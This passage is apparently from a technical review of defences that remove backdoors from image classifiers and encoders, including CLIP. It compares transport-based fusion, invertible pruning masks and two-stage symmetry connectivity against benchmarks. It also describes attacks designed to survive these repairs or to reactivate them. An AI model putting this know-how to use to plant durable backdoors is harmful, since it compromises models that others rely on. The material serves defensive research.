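0.5w₄ + 0.15w₁ + 0.05w₂ + 0.05w₃

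A plain average of the two networks would give 0.5w₄, the old backdoor neuron at half strength. Transport keeps the 0.5w₄ but adds weights that respond to ordinary features. The algorithm also adjusts the connections into the next layer to match.

The table shows what each step contributes on CIFAR-10. The backdoored networks are the same as in the previous table.

| Attack | After pruning | Plain average | Fusion by transport |
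|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.0% / 1.6% | 91.3% / 81.1% | 90.1% / 1.1% |
| Blended | 69.1% / 4.7% | 92.1% / 16.8% | 92.0% / 1.6% |
| LF | 54.2% / 0.8% | 91.0% / 60.4% | 87.7% / 9.7% |
| SSBA | 40.6% / 0.0% | 89.8% / 40.6% | 85.3% / 9.5% |

Fusing with the backdoored network can bring the backdoor back, and plain averaging does so for all four attacks. Transport mostly prevents this. Lin and colleagues suggest this may be because a backdoor occupies few neurons, so diluting them can disable it, while the ordinary task is spread over many neurons that barely change.

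Their tests of the shares b_j support this account. Fusion worked consistently only when the shares followed the weight changes, and it did poorly with random or equal shares. In the example above, equal shares would leave every neuron where it was, so the result would again be the plain average. But dilution has limits, since attack success for LF and SSBA rose to nearly 10% after fusion, and SSBA's clean accuracy stayed more than seven points below its original level.

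Over 16 combinations of attack and dataset, the method lowered attack success by an average of 94 percentage points and clean accuracy by 3. On the seven CIFAR-10 networks that both papers repaired, the method averaged 88.6% clean accuracy and 5.8% attack success, compared with 91.9% and 2.3% for the 2024 method, which uses clean data. A defender without data can't measure clean accuracy, so they can't check whether the method's settings suit the network.

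The fused network lies on a straight line between the transported network and the backdoored one. In the BadNets tests, λ worked best between 0.4 and 0.8, so the backdoored network's share was 20% to 60%. Min and colleagues mixed ordinary repaired networks with backdoored ones in the same way and found that the attack returned once the backdoored network's share exceeded half. A fused network may therefore be close to the region where its backdoor works. A retuning test would be especially useful here, but Lin and colleagues did not report one.

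### Invertible pruning masks

If pruning could separate the backdoor from the ordinary task cleanly enough, it would leave little to repair. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, try to achieve this by learning two opposite ways to prune the same network. One mask should remove the backdoor and keep the ordinary task, and its inverse should do the reverse. Each channel of a convolutional layer has two trainable numbers between 0 and 1, a and s, which determine the mask m and the inverse mask m̄:

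m = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s·σ(k(0.5 − a))

m̄ = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s·σ(k(a − 0.5))

σ is the sigmoid function, and k = 20 makes it close to a switch. When s is near 1, both masks keep the channel, which lets the two tasks share most of the network. When s is near 0, one mask keeps the channel and the other prunes it, depending on whether a is above or below 0.5.

Training first adjusts the masks so that the masked network keeps its clean predictions and the inverse-masked network loses them. It then searches for changes to clean images that fool both the full network and the inverse-masked network in the same way. Because the inverse-masked network has lost the channels it needs for ordinary classification, these changes are more likely to exploit the backdoor. Training then adjusts the masks until the masked network labels the altered images correctly, and the search starts again.

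Dunnett and colleagues tested the method on 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning rate. The table gives medians. Both accuracy columns are percentages of the original clean accuracy, and the last column shows how far accuracy on triggered images falls below it.

| Method | Clean images per class | Clean accuracy lost | Attack success | Shortfall on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
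| Fine-pruning | 2 | 3.2% | 29.5% | 66.5% |
| Invertible masks | 2 | 17.3% | 5.6% | 38.9% |
| FT-SAM | 2 | 19.0% | 4.6% | 55.3% |
| SAU | 2 | 23.5% | 1.9% | 57.7% |
| Fine-pruning | 100 | 0.4% | 12.4% | 36.7% |
| Invertible masks | 100 | 6.5% | 4.2% | 21.2% |
| FT-SAM | 100 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 15.5% |
| SAU | 100 | 4.5% | 2.3% | 37.1% |

With two images per class, the masks recover the correct label for more triggered images than either fine-tuning method does. With 100 per class, FT-SAM is better on all three measures. Pruning can only remove channels, so it cannot use the extra images to repair the damage it causes.

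The masks did badly when Dunnett and colleagues tried to reactivate the backdoor. Their attacker can't change the weights, but can query the repaired network without limit and adjust each triggered image until the network outputs the attacker's label again. Over ten networks trained on traffic signs, attack success rose to an average of 60% after repair with the masks, 61% after FT-SAM and 40% after SAU. The masks held it below 50% in four of the ten cases in their table, although Dunnett and colleagues write that it was half. Attack success was highest for SSBA, at 98% on one architecture and 94% on the other.

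SAU's advantage is also smaller than it looks. Under this attack, networks repaired by SAU fell short of their original accuracy by 67% on average, compared with 69% for the masks, so the SAU networks gave many images a wrong label other than the attacker's. Some of these errors probably reflect the vulnerability to adversarial inputs that ordinary networks also have, but the test did not include any networks that had never had a backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues propose following the masks with FT-SAM or SAU, which would add the missing repair stage, but FT-SAM's result here gives little reason to expect it to make the removal last.

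## Two-stage symmetry connectivity: using permuted copies of the network

Selective amnesia damages a network and then retrains it. Two-stage symmetry connectivity (TSC) also damages and then repairs the network, but it uses trained curves for both steps. Peng and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as their retest of mode connectivity repair. The defender needs one suspect network, a small set of clean data and knowledge of how the network was originally trained. The first curve connects the suspect network to a copy of itself with the neurons in a different order.

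### Permutation symmetry and neuron alignment

Consider a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies x by its input weight and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network then multiplies each result by an output weight and adds the two together. With input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), it computes

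ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

If x is 3, the neurons produce 3 and 0, so the output is 3. If x is −3, they produce 0 and 3, and the output is −3.

Swapping the neurons gives input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1). This only changes the order of the two terms in the sum, so the output is still x. But if we average the two sets of weights, every weight is zero, and the network outputs zero for every input. There is therefore a barrier on the straight line between the two networks. A mixture at position t on this line computes (1 − 2t)²x, so at t = 0.4 only 4% of the original output is left.

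The same symmetry exists in every hidden layer of a larger network. If the permutation matrix P_l describes the new order of the neurons in layer l, that layer's weights W_l become

P_l W_l P_{l−1}ᵀ

P_l reorders the neurons in layer l, and P_{l−1}ᵀ rearranges their incoming connections to match the new order of the previous layer. A layer of ten neurons has 3.6 million possible orders, and real layers often have hundreds of neurons.

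Neuron alignment looks for the order that makes one network most like another. For networks A and B, it solves the following problem in each layer:

minimise over P: Σ_i ‖x_i^A − P x_i^B‖²

Here x_i^A and x_i^B are the two networks' features in that layer for clean image i. Peng and colleagues measure the correlation between every neuron in A and every neuron in B, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total correlation.

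Alignment sometimes removes the barrier between separately trained networks. Kiss and colleagues report that the first success required layer normalization and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Later work extended the method to other kinds of normalization and, with a broader set of symmetries, to transformers. In Kiss and colleagues' own tests on ResNet-20 networks 16 times wider than usual, moving a tenth of the way towards an aligned network raised accuracy by 0.18 points on average, while the same move towards an unaligned network lowered it by 0.07.

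### Why the copy has to be misaligned

The single-network version of mode connectivity repair starts training with the curve's middle point halfway between the suspect network and its fine-tuned copy, so the curve begins as a straight line. If both ends lie in the same basin, the clean loss along this line is already low, and training on clean images barely bends it. If the trigger also works at both ends, the networks in between are blends of two very similar backdoored networks. For an SSBA backdoor at 5% poisoning, Peng and colleagues plotted the loss on triggered images, measured against the attacker's label. It stayed low along the curve, so the attack kept working.

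TSC avoids this by turning neuron alignment around. It reorders the copy to make its features as different as possible from the original's:

maximise over P: Σ_i ‖x_i − P x_i‖²

The algorithm looks for the pairing of neurons with the lowest total correlation. Suppose a layer has three neurons, a, b and c, and the correlations are 0.8 between a and b, 0.1 between a and c, and −0.3 between b and c. Leaving every neuron in place gives a total of 3, because each neuron has a correlation of 1 with itself. Moving all three around in a cycle gives 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. The algorithm chooses to swap b and c and leave a in place, which gives the lowest total, 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4.

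Reordering leaves the copy's backdoor intact but changes the starting point for training the curve. As in the two-neuron example, mixing the two networks can destroy most of what they compute, for both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Training then has to rebuild the middle of the curve from clean images, which don't link the trigger to the attacker's label. On this account, the first stage of TSC works much like selective amnesia.

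The rebuilding is possible only if a low-loss curve connects the network to the copy. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) used symmetries to count the separate pieces that make up the minima of linear networks. They showed that skip connections, which residual networks have, reduce their number. If this also holds for networks with ReLU units, residual networks should be easier to connect to their reordered copies.

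### The procedure

Let θ_p be the network under repair, which at the start is the backdoored network. For image classifiers, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Copy θ_p and reorder the copy's neurons, layer by layer, to make it as misaligned with θ_p as possible on the clean images.
2. Train a quadratic Bézier curve from θ_p to the reordered copy for 200 epochs on the clean images.
3. Take the network at t = 0.4 on this curve.
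4. Reorder that network's neurons to align it with θ_p as closely as possible.
5. Train another curve, from θ_p to the realigned network, for 200 epochs on the same images.
6. Take the network at t = 0.4 on the new curve and fine-tune it for five epochs at a very low learning rate.
7. Make the result the new θ_p and return to step 1, for three rounds in total.

Steps 1 to 3, the first stage, break the backdoor, and steps 4 to 6, the second stage, restore clean accuracy. Only the first round uses the original backdoored network as an endpoint. In later rounds, both curves start from the previous round's result.

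The repair trains two curves in each of three rounds, each curve for 200 epochs, or 1,200 epochs in total. With 5% of the training data, this takes as much computation as 60 epochs on the full set, and the brief fine-tuning adds less than one more. Peng and colleagues trained the original networks for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet100, so the repair takes about 60% and 30% as much computation as the original training. Mode connectivity repair, which trains one curve for 200 epochs, takes the equivalent of ten full epochs. Since TSC needs only modestly less computation than retraining, its main advantage is that it needs far less clean data.

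### What each stage and round does

Peng and colleagues measured attack success and clean accuracy along every curve for the SSBA backdoor at 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10. Both ends of the first-stage curve have the full backdoor and full clean accuracy, and both scores fall steeply and roughly symmetrically towards the middle. The network at t = 0.4 has therefore lost much of its backdoor but also some of its accuracy. The accuracy scale on their plots starts at 60% for the first two rounds and 70% for the third, which suggests that accuracy falls less in the last round.

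The second-stage curve runs from θ_p to this damaged network. Clean accuracy and attack success both fall along it, but clean accuracy falls much more slowly than on the first curve. Near the middle, attack success is well below its level on the curve from mode connectivity repair, while clean accuracy is still fairly high. The attack success rate along the second-stage curve falls further with each round.

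One round is not enough because the second stage brings back a large part of the network it started from. If θ_r is the realigned network and θ the trained middle point, the network at t = 0.4 is

0.6θ_p + 0.4θ_r + 0.48(θ − ½(θ_p + θ_r))

The first two terms are the point on the straight line, and θ_p supplies 60% of it. In Min and colleagues' straight-line tests of ordinary repairs, a share that large was enough to bring the attack back. Repeating the procedure reduces the original network's share of the straight-line part from 60% after one round to 36% after two and 22% after three. These figures are rough because they ignore the bend in the curve and the weights that θ_r inherits from θ_p.

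After three rounds, the attack success rate had fallen from 94.9% to 2.2% and clean accuracy from 93.3% to 89.4%. The number of rounds needed depends on the poisoning rate. At 1% poisoning, Peng and colleagues needed three rounds to stop every attack they tested. At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, fewer rounds removed backdoors such as BadNets, the input-aware attack and the label-consistent attack.

The first curve of the first round is the best evidence that misalignment matters. It starts from the same backdoored network as mode connectivity repair and trains for the same number of epochs, but attack success falls much faster along it. Comparing the final scores is less fair, because TSC trains six curves and mode connectivity repair trains one. Peng and colleagues did not test three rounds of mode connectivity repair. They also did not test TSC without the realignment in step 4, so we don't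 know how much the realignment contributes to clean accuracy.

### The theorem

Peng and colleagues support the design with a theorem about three trained networks, A, B and C, with the same architecture. It compares a curve from A to B with a curve from A to C. Let M_l(A, B) be the squared distance between the features of A and B in layer l, summed over a dataset D. The theorem assumes that:

- the activation function and the loss are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs;
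- all three networks are close to optimal on D;
- M_l(A, B) ≤ M_l(A, C) in every layer;
- B and C have weights of equal norm in every layer;
- the two curves have bends of equal norm in every layer, where the bend is the displacement of the middle point from halfway between the ends.

Under these conditions, there are upper bounds U_AB and U_AC on the average loss along the two curves, with U_AB ≤ U_AC.

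The proof follows the features through the network. At position t on the curve from A to B, the first layer's features differ from A's by at most

t‖x₁^B − x₁^A‖ + 2t(1 − t)‖W̃₁‖‖x₀‖

Here x₀ is the input and W̃₁ is the first layer of the bend. The first term is larger for the curve whose far end has features further from A's, and the second term is the same for both curves by assumption. The Lipschitz conditions extend this ordering through the later layers to the loss.

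A corollary applies the theorem to versions of one network with its neurons reordered. The bound is lowest when the network at the far end of the path is aligned with A, higher when its neurons keep their existing order, and highest when it is misaligned. Peng and colleagues justify the first stage by the increase in the bound from the existing order to misalignment, and the second by the decrease from the existing order to alignment.

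The theorem ranks upper bounds on the losses, not the actual losses. If the bounds are 2 for an aligned end and 5 for a misaligned one, the actual losses could be 1.5 and 0.5. The loss on triggered images can therefore be higher when the copy is misaligned, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will be.

The ordering also applies to clean images, so the theorem cannot explain why misalignment would harm the backdoor more than the ordinary task. That difference presumably comes from training the curve on clean images only, but the theorem holds whatever data the curve is trained on.

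Two of the assumptions are also doubtful here. The two bends are unlikely to have equal norms, because a curve to an aligned network can be almost straight, while a curve to a misaligned one has to bend around a barrier. In the second stage, one endpoint is the damaged network from the first, which is not close to optimal on either clean or triggered images. The case for TSC therefore depends on the experiments.

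### Choosing t and the number of rounds

Peng and colleagues varied both settings on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over 12 attacks at 5% poisoning. Raising t towards 0.5 removed more of the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy. From 0.5 to 0.95, accuracy recovered and the repair became less effective. This is expected from the symmetry, because when t is high the first-stage network is close to the reordered copy, which still has the whole backdoor. Realigning it then gives a network close to the original, so the second stage can remove little of the backdoor.

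Additional rounds also removed more of the backdoor and made the results more consistent across attacks, but reduced accuracy somewhat. Peng and colleagues chose t = 0.4 and three rounds for classifiers, and suggest higher values of both for a cautious defender. They use the same t in both stages to keep the method simple.

A defender cannot tune these settings by measuring attack success, so the defaults need to work on other networks. They worked on ImageNet100 with a 50-layer ResNet, on a set of German traffic signs, and on CIFAR-10 with two other architectures, VGG-19 and Inception-v3. The highest attack success rates after repair were 9.1% with VGG-19 and 6.9% with Inception-v3, both for the Blended attack.

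In every supervised test, the attack success rate after TSC was below Peng and colleagues' rather lenient threshold of 15%. The worst result was 14.5%, for Narcissus at 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10. Blended attacks also still succeeded 10% to 13% of the time in several tests.

### Image encoders trained without labels

Many repairs need labelled images, but an image encoder may have been trained without any. SimCLR, for example, makes two randomly altered versions of each image and trains the encoder to give them similar features and to give different images different features. A user then trains a small classifier on these features for a task. The BadEncoder attack trains the encoder to give triggered images the features of the target class, so the classifier inherits the backdoor even if all the user's data are clean.

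TSC and mode connectivity repair can both train their curves with the encoder's own loss, so neither needs labels. Peng and colleagues compared the two on backdoored SimCLR encoders, with t = 0.25 for both and two rounds for TSC. They also tested SSL-Cleanse, which is designed for such encoders and estimates the trigger, then unlearns it. STL10 is a set of photographs in ten classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success.

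| Encoder's training data | Task | No repair | Mode connectivity repair | SSL-Cleanse | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL10 | 76.7% / 99.7% | 74.9% / 7.9% | 70.5% / 2.4% | 71.1% / 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 81.1% / 98.8% | 75.5% / 0.5% | 75.5% / 1.2% | 77.6% / 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 63.1% / 98.7% | 57.4% / 65.6% | 61.0% / 8.0% | 64.1% / 10.3% |
| ImageNet | STL10 | 94.9% / 99.0% | 90.2% / 2.1% | 88.7% / 1.7% | 87.0% / 3.1% |
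| ImageNet | Traffic signs | 75.9% / 99.8% | 72.4% / 0.1% | 67.6% / 1.8% | 69.5% / 6.5% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 72.6% / 99.2% | 71.3% / 34.2% | 68.0% / 8.0% | 66.4% / 3.6% |

TSC's advantage over mode connectivity repair comes entirely from SVHN. On the other two tasks, both methods removed the backdoor, and mode connectivity repair usually kept more clean accuracy. But a defender can't tell in advance which kind of backdoor an encoder has, so TSC's consistency justifies losing some accuracy. SSL-Cleanse was just as consistent and lost slightly more accuracy on average.

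Results were similar for CTRL, an attack that hides a faint frequency pattern in the images. In all eight tests, TSC lowered attack success to 7.4% or less, while mode connectivity repair brought it below 15% only on STL10. Some of these backdoors were already weak before the defenses were applied, and the weakest worked only 17% of the time.

Defenders can also add a classifier to the encoder and apply a repair that needs labels. Peng and colleagues tried this with I-BAU and SAU, using 5% of the training data for each task, and most of the networks lost much of their accuracy. With the CIFAR-10 encoder, accuracy on STL10 fell from 76.7% to 30.1% after I-BAU and to 21.5% after SAU.

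The gap between TSC and mode connectivity repair was much larger on CLIP. Peng and colleagues planted a BadEncoder backdoor in CLIP's image encoder, then repaired the encoder with MS-COCO, a set of about 120,000 captioned photographs. They used MS-COCO instead of the usual 5% of the training data because CLIP's training data are not public. They trained each curve for only two epochs, so the whole repair took eight passes through the photographs.

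The table shows zero-shot classification, in which CLIP chooses the caption that best matches each image and the user doesn't train a classifier. Food101 contains photos of dishes, and VOC 2007 photos of everyday objects.

| Task | No repair | Mode connectivity repair | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 94.1% / 99.9% | 91.5% / 99.9% | 90.3% / 0.9% |
| Food101 | 67.7% / 100% | 66.5% / 99.6% | 61.7% / 0.3% |
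| VOC 2007 | 71.2% / 99.9% | 70.1% / 99.1% | 75.1% / 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.0% / 99.4% | 62.5% / 99.1% | 41.6% / 1.3% |
| Traffic signs | 29.9% / 99.4% | 24.7% / 99.3% | 17.2% / 2.0% |

Mode connectivity repair had almost no effect on the backdoor, while TSC nearly eliminated it. But TSC also lowered CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 28 points. Peng and colleagues suggest that the repair data, which came from MS-COCO, are responsible. MS-COCO's photographs resemble those in VOC 2007, where accuracy rose, much more than they resemble the small images in CIFAR-10 or the traffic signs. With a classifier trained on CLIP's features, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 79.3%, so the features still held most of the useful information, and the repair had mainly disturbed their match with the captions.

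A model like CLIP is valuable because it handles many different tasks. Repairing it on one narrow dataset can worsen its performance on other tasks, even when the repair removes the backdoor. A defender who tested the repaired model only on images like those in MS-COCO would not notice this loss.

### Attacks designed against the method

An attacker who expects TSC could try to make the trigger work all along the curve that the defender will train. Peng and colleagues built such an attack. Their attacker controls the training, makes a misaligned copy of the backdoored network, and trains a curve between the two on a mixture of clean and poisoned images. This training also updates the two networks at the ends of the curve, as in the attack on mode connectivity repair described earlier. The attacker then releases one of these two networks.

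TSC removed these backdoors with its usual settings. The highest attack success rate after repair was 7.3% on CIFAR-10, 9.6% on ImageNet100 and 6.1% for the SimCLR encoders. The attacker's curve had a low loss on triggered images, but the defender's curve, trained on clean images, followed a different path through weight space. Peng and colleagues add that many reorderings can satisfy the objective in step 1, so the defender's copy may not be the one the attacker prepared for.

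This attack was too weak to test TSC rigorously. After repair on CIFAR-10, the adapted version of Blended succeeded 7.3% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the ordinary version, and the success rates of the other seven attacks changed by less than a percentage point. The attacker also prepared for only one curve, while TSC trains six.

The flatness-aware attack by Pham and colleagues is a more serious challenge, because it simulates fine-tuning on clean data while keeping the backdoor intact. TSC reduced its success rate to 8.9% or less in every test. The attack from He and colleagues, which also uses sharpness, fell to 7.4% or less. Neither attack was designed with TSC in mind. A stronger attacker could simulate TSC itself instead of ordinary fine-tuning, though nobody seems to have tried this. Each full simulation would take about 60 epochs if the attacker used as much data as the defender,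 which is feasible for someone who already controls the training.

### Lost accuracy and the missing retuning test

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that removing a backdoor with TSC sometimes lowers clean accuracy, and they leave improving this trade-off to future work. When they ran TSC on networks that never had a backdoor, clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10, from 99.2% to 98.3% on traffic signs and from 84.3% to 81.4% on ImageNet100.

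The losses were often larger on backdoored networks. On ImageNet100, the accuracy of a network with a Blended backdoor at 1% poisoning fell from 84.9% to 75.9%, three times the loss of the clean network. Even a network on which the label-consistent attack had failed, with an attack success rate of 0.6% before repair, lost 3.9 points, which removing a backdoor can't explain. Peng and colleagues do not report repeated runs for the classifiers, so some of these differences may be chance.

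They also don't report whether the repaired networks label triggered images correctly.

Peng and colleagues did not run a retuning test on TSC, and no one else appears to have published one. TSC might pass, because repeating the procedure may move the network further from its backdoored weights than an ordinary repair does. But it trains only on clean images, as do FT-SAM and feature shift tuning, which both failed Min and colleagues' retuning test. TSC also realigns the network with its predecessor in every round, which may keep the network close to the region where the backdoor works.

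Such a test would need to include difficult triggers. When Zhu and colleagues, who designed BI-BAU, tried to reactivate backdoors in vision transformers repaired with path-aware minimization, the repair held up against BadNets, WaNet and the input-aware attack but failed against Refool, SIG and Narcissus. Narcissus is also the attack that TSC came closest to failing to remove, even before any reactivation attempt.

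## Attack success against clean accuracy on the same models

Two-stage symmetry connectivity (TSC) reduces clean accuracy somewhat. We can judge whether the loss is reasonable by comparing TSC with other methods on the same networks. Peng and colleagues ran TSC and seven other methods on the same backdoored networks, with the same supply of clean data (5% of the training set).

### The averages

The table averages results over 36 backdoored networks on CIFAR-10 and 22 on ImageNet100. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 10% on CIFAR-10 and were 0.5% or 1% on ImageNet100. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success.

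| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 92.2% / 89.0% | 81.3% / 80.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.4% / 36.6% | 83.7% / 35.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 92.0% / 43.5% | 78.2% / 37.2% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 92.9% / 68.6% | 84.6% / 76.0% |
| ANP | 86.5% / 23.0% | 78.2% / 61.9% |
| FT-SAM | 92.8% / 27.0% | 83.6% / 40.1% |
| I-BAU | 89.3% / 18.5% | 72.1% / 24.9% |
| SAU | 90.1% / 5.4% | 74.3% / 4.4% |
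| TSC | 90.6% / 5.2% | 78.8% / 3.4% |

The first row is a poor baseline for accuracy because some attacks had already lowered the networks' accuracy. Networks that never had a backdoor scored 93.1% on CIFAR-10 and 84.3% on ImageNet100. TSC's repaired networks scored 2.5 and 5.5 points lower.

For most methods in the table, another method has both higher clean accuracy and lower attack success. The exceptions are mode connectivity repair and TSC on both datasets, FT-SAM on CIFAR-10, and fine-pruning on ImageNet100. Mode connectivity repair is an exception only because it barely changes the networks, so the choice on ImageNet100 is between fine-pruning and TSC. Fine-pruning keeps five more points of clean accuracy than TSC, but the attack still succeeds a third of the time.

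The trade-off is clearer in one ImageNet100 network with a Blended backdoor at 0.5% poisoning. Before repair, its clean accuracy was 84.4% and its attack success rate was 94.3%. FT-SAM kept 83.4% clean accuracy but left attack success at 75%. SAU cut attack success to 3.7%, but clean accuracy fell to 73.8%. TSC came between them, with 76.6% clean accuracy and 12.6% attack success.

*BackdoorBench* combines the two scores into one number:

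DER = ½(drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1)

Both drops are fractions, and a negative drop counts as zero. On this network, FT-SAM scores 0.59, TSC 0.87 and SAU 0.90. SAU scores highest because the formula gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success. A defender who thinks a point of accuracy is worth between about 3.3 and 9 points of attack success should prefer TSC, and one who thinks it is worth more than that should prefer FT-SAM.

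### SAU's lost accuracy

SAU and TSC are closer on CIFAR-10 than their averages suggest. Attack success was lower after SAU than after TSC on 24 of the 36 networks, but SAU left it above 15% on four others, all at 1% poisoning. SAU's average accuracy is lower because one network, with a BadNets backdoor at 1% poisoning, fell to 65.4%. Without that network, SAU averages 90.8%, slightly better than TSC.

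On ImageNet100, SAU left 21 of the 22 networks with lower clean accuracy than TSC did. It lowered accuracy by eight points even on a network where the label-consistent attack had failed, so removing a backdoor can't explain the loss.

Clean accuracy fell most on traffic signs. After SAU, one network classified 10.3% of clean images correctly and another 6.3%, down from about 98%. I-BAU left two networks at 14.4% and 6.1%, and FT-SAM left one at zero. Attack success was also zero in all five cases, so they count as successful defences under Peng and colleagues' 15% threshold.

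They blame SAU's aggressive unlearning and the lack of a guarantee that training on its loss converges. That may explain the sudden collapses, but the steady drop in clean accuracy on ImageNet100 looks more like the usual effect of training against perturbations. The traffic-sign results also need checking, because the published figures for I-BAU and SAU are identical to two decimal places in six tests.

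### Limits of the comparison

The 15% threshold is lenient, especially with 100 classes. On the ImageNet100 network where the label-consistent attack had failed, only 0.6% of triggered images received the attacker's label before any repair. TSC left that rate at 12.6% on the Blended network, so the backdoor there was much weaker but still present.

Including failed attacks also makes every method look better. The label-consistent attack at 0.5% poisoning counts as a successful removal for all eight methods, although there was no backdoor to remove. Leaving it out raises FT-SAM's average attack success on ImageNet100 from 40.1% to 42.0% and doesn't change the ranking of the methods.

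A more serious problem is that Peng and colleagues were testing their own method. They chose TSC's settings after measuring attack success on CIFAR-10 networks poisoned at 5% with 12 attacks. A third of the networks in the CIFAR-10 average were poisoned with the same attacks at the same rate. The other methods mostly ran with fixed default settings. FT-SAM used a search radius of 0.2, a tenth of what its designers used on CIFAR-10. If both groups scaled the perturbation in the same way, this put FT-SAM at a disadvantage. TSC also trained for 1,200 passes over the clean data, compared with 100 for FT-SAM.

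Nobody tried to restore the backdoors in these models. In Min and colleagues' retuning test, attack success returned to 87% after FT-SAM. In a separate test by Zhu and colleagues, who designed BI-BAU, it returned to 78% after SAU. The low attack success rates in the table may therefore not last.

### Other benchmarks

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) tests the ranking more independently than *BackdoorBench*, which designers of FT-SAM and SAU helped write. It uses a modified version of the *BackdoorBench* code to compare 16 methods designed by other groups. The tests cover 288 combinations of attack, dataset, architecture and poisoning rate, with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class.

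Only FT-SAM and SAU clearly beat plain fine-tuning at removing backdoors and restoring correct labels, and both lost more clean accuracy. I-BAU did worse than plain fine-tuning on all three measures. Feature shift tuning had slightly lower attack success than plain fine-tuning but labelled fewer triggered images correctly. None of the newer pruning methods had better median results than fine-pruning, which dates from 2018.

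These results agree with Peng and colleagues' on I-BAU and on SAU, which removes backdoors well but loses a lot of accuracy. FT-SAM does much better here than in Peng and colleagues' results. In Dunnett and colleagues' 2025 tests with ten images per class, FT-SAM had a median attack success rate of 4.8% and lost 3.6% of the original accuracy, while SAU's figures were 2.0% and 11.6%.

Part of the difference comes from using medians. In Peng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the median attack success rate after FT-SAM was 10.9%, well below the 27.0% average, because FT-SAM either removed most of a backdoor or left most of it in place. The choice of attacks matters even more. After FT-SAM, the success rate averaged 12% on the 24 networks with older attacks, but 57% on the 12 with Narcissus or the attacks by Pham and colleagues and by He and colleagues. Dunnett and colleagues tested none of these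 newer attacks. After SAU or TSC, the success rate averaged between 4% and 7% on both groups of networks.

Dunnett and colleagues found that FT-SAM also did markedly worse at low poisoning rates, although the rate made little difference to most methods. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the label-consistent attack still worked 57% of the time after FT-SAM at 5% poisoning, but only 3% of the time at 10%. *BackdoorBench* offers an explanation based on plain fine-tuning. A network with this backdoor already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly at 5% poisoning, compared with 92% at 10%, so training had little to change at the lower rate.

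*BackdoorBench* also found Blended hard to remove on all four of its datasets, and most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three simpler ones. These findings are consistent with the ImageNet100 results, but both benchmarks predate TSC, so they can't confirm its scores.

### Choosing settings without the trigger

Defenders can measure clean accuracy but not attack success, and the Blended network on ImageNet100 shows that clean accuracy alone can be misleading. Mode connectivity repair had the highest clean accuracy of the repairs, 85.6%, but the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. If the defender rejected any repair that lowered clean accuracy by more than five points, every remaining method would leave attack success at 63% or higher. The defender would have to allow a drop of about 8 points to accept TSC, and about 11 to accept SAU.

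The same problem arises within a single method, TSC. Clean accuracy and attack success rise and fall together as the curve position t changes, so a defender who picked t for the best accuracy would end up near one end of the range, where the repair is weakest.

Clean accuracy is more useful as a limit than as a goal. The defender sets a floor and then chooses the strongest repair that stays above it. With TSC, the defender picks the largest t, up to 0.5, that keeps clean accuracy above the floor. With path-aware minimization, the defender picks the largest step size ρ that does so, and Min and colleagues suggested a floor of 92%.

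Such a floor is hard to apply with little data. Suppose a defender holds out 500 clean images to score each setting. At 92% accuracy, the standard error is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. In Min and colleagues' Blended test, ρ = 0.7 gave a clean accuracy of 92.1%, so it would fail a 92% floor almost half the time by chance. A defender who then retreated to ρ = 0.3 would get a network whose attack success rose to 10.1% after retuning, instead of 2.6%. Holding out more images would reduce the error but leave fewer for the repair, a conflict that Dunnett and colleagues also point out.

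The right value for the floor is also unclear. One CIFAR-10 network with a label-consistent backdoor at 10% poisoning started at 84.5% clean accuracy. No method in Peng and colleagues' comparison raised it to 92%, so a fixed floor of 92% would have rejected every repair. That includes TSC's, which raised clean accuracy to 90.0% and cut attack success to 2.7%. A floor six points below the suspect network's own accuracy, the allowance Zhao and colleagues suggested, would have accepted anything above 78.5%.

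One way around this is to prefer methods whose results depend little on their settings. *BackdoorBench* varied one setting for each defence and found that I-BAU's scores changed little, while ANP's changed a lot. Other tests of ANP support this finding. With 100 clean images per class, its median loss of accuracy was zero in Dunnett and colleagues' 2025 tests, but its average loss was nearly six points in Peng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

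A defender could also calibrate a method on networks with known triggers, which *BackdoorBench* provides for download. This would help only if the unknown backdoor behaved like the known ones, but attacks differed greatly in both benchmarks.

### Repairing a network that never had a backdoor

A defender who isn't sure whether a network has a backdoor may repair a network that has none. Peng and colleagues measured how much clean accuracy this loses by running each method on networks trained without poisoned data. The table gives the loss in percentage points.

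| Method | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| ANP | 10.0 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| FT-SAM | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| I-BAU | 5.7 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| SAU | 3.2 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| TSC | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

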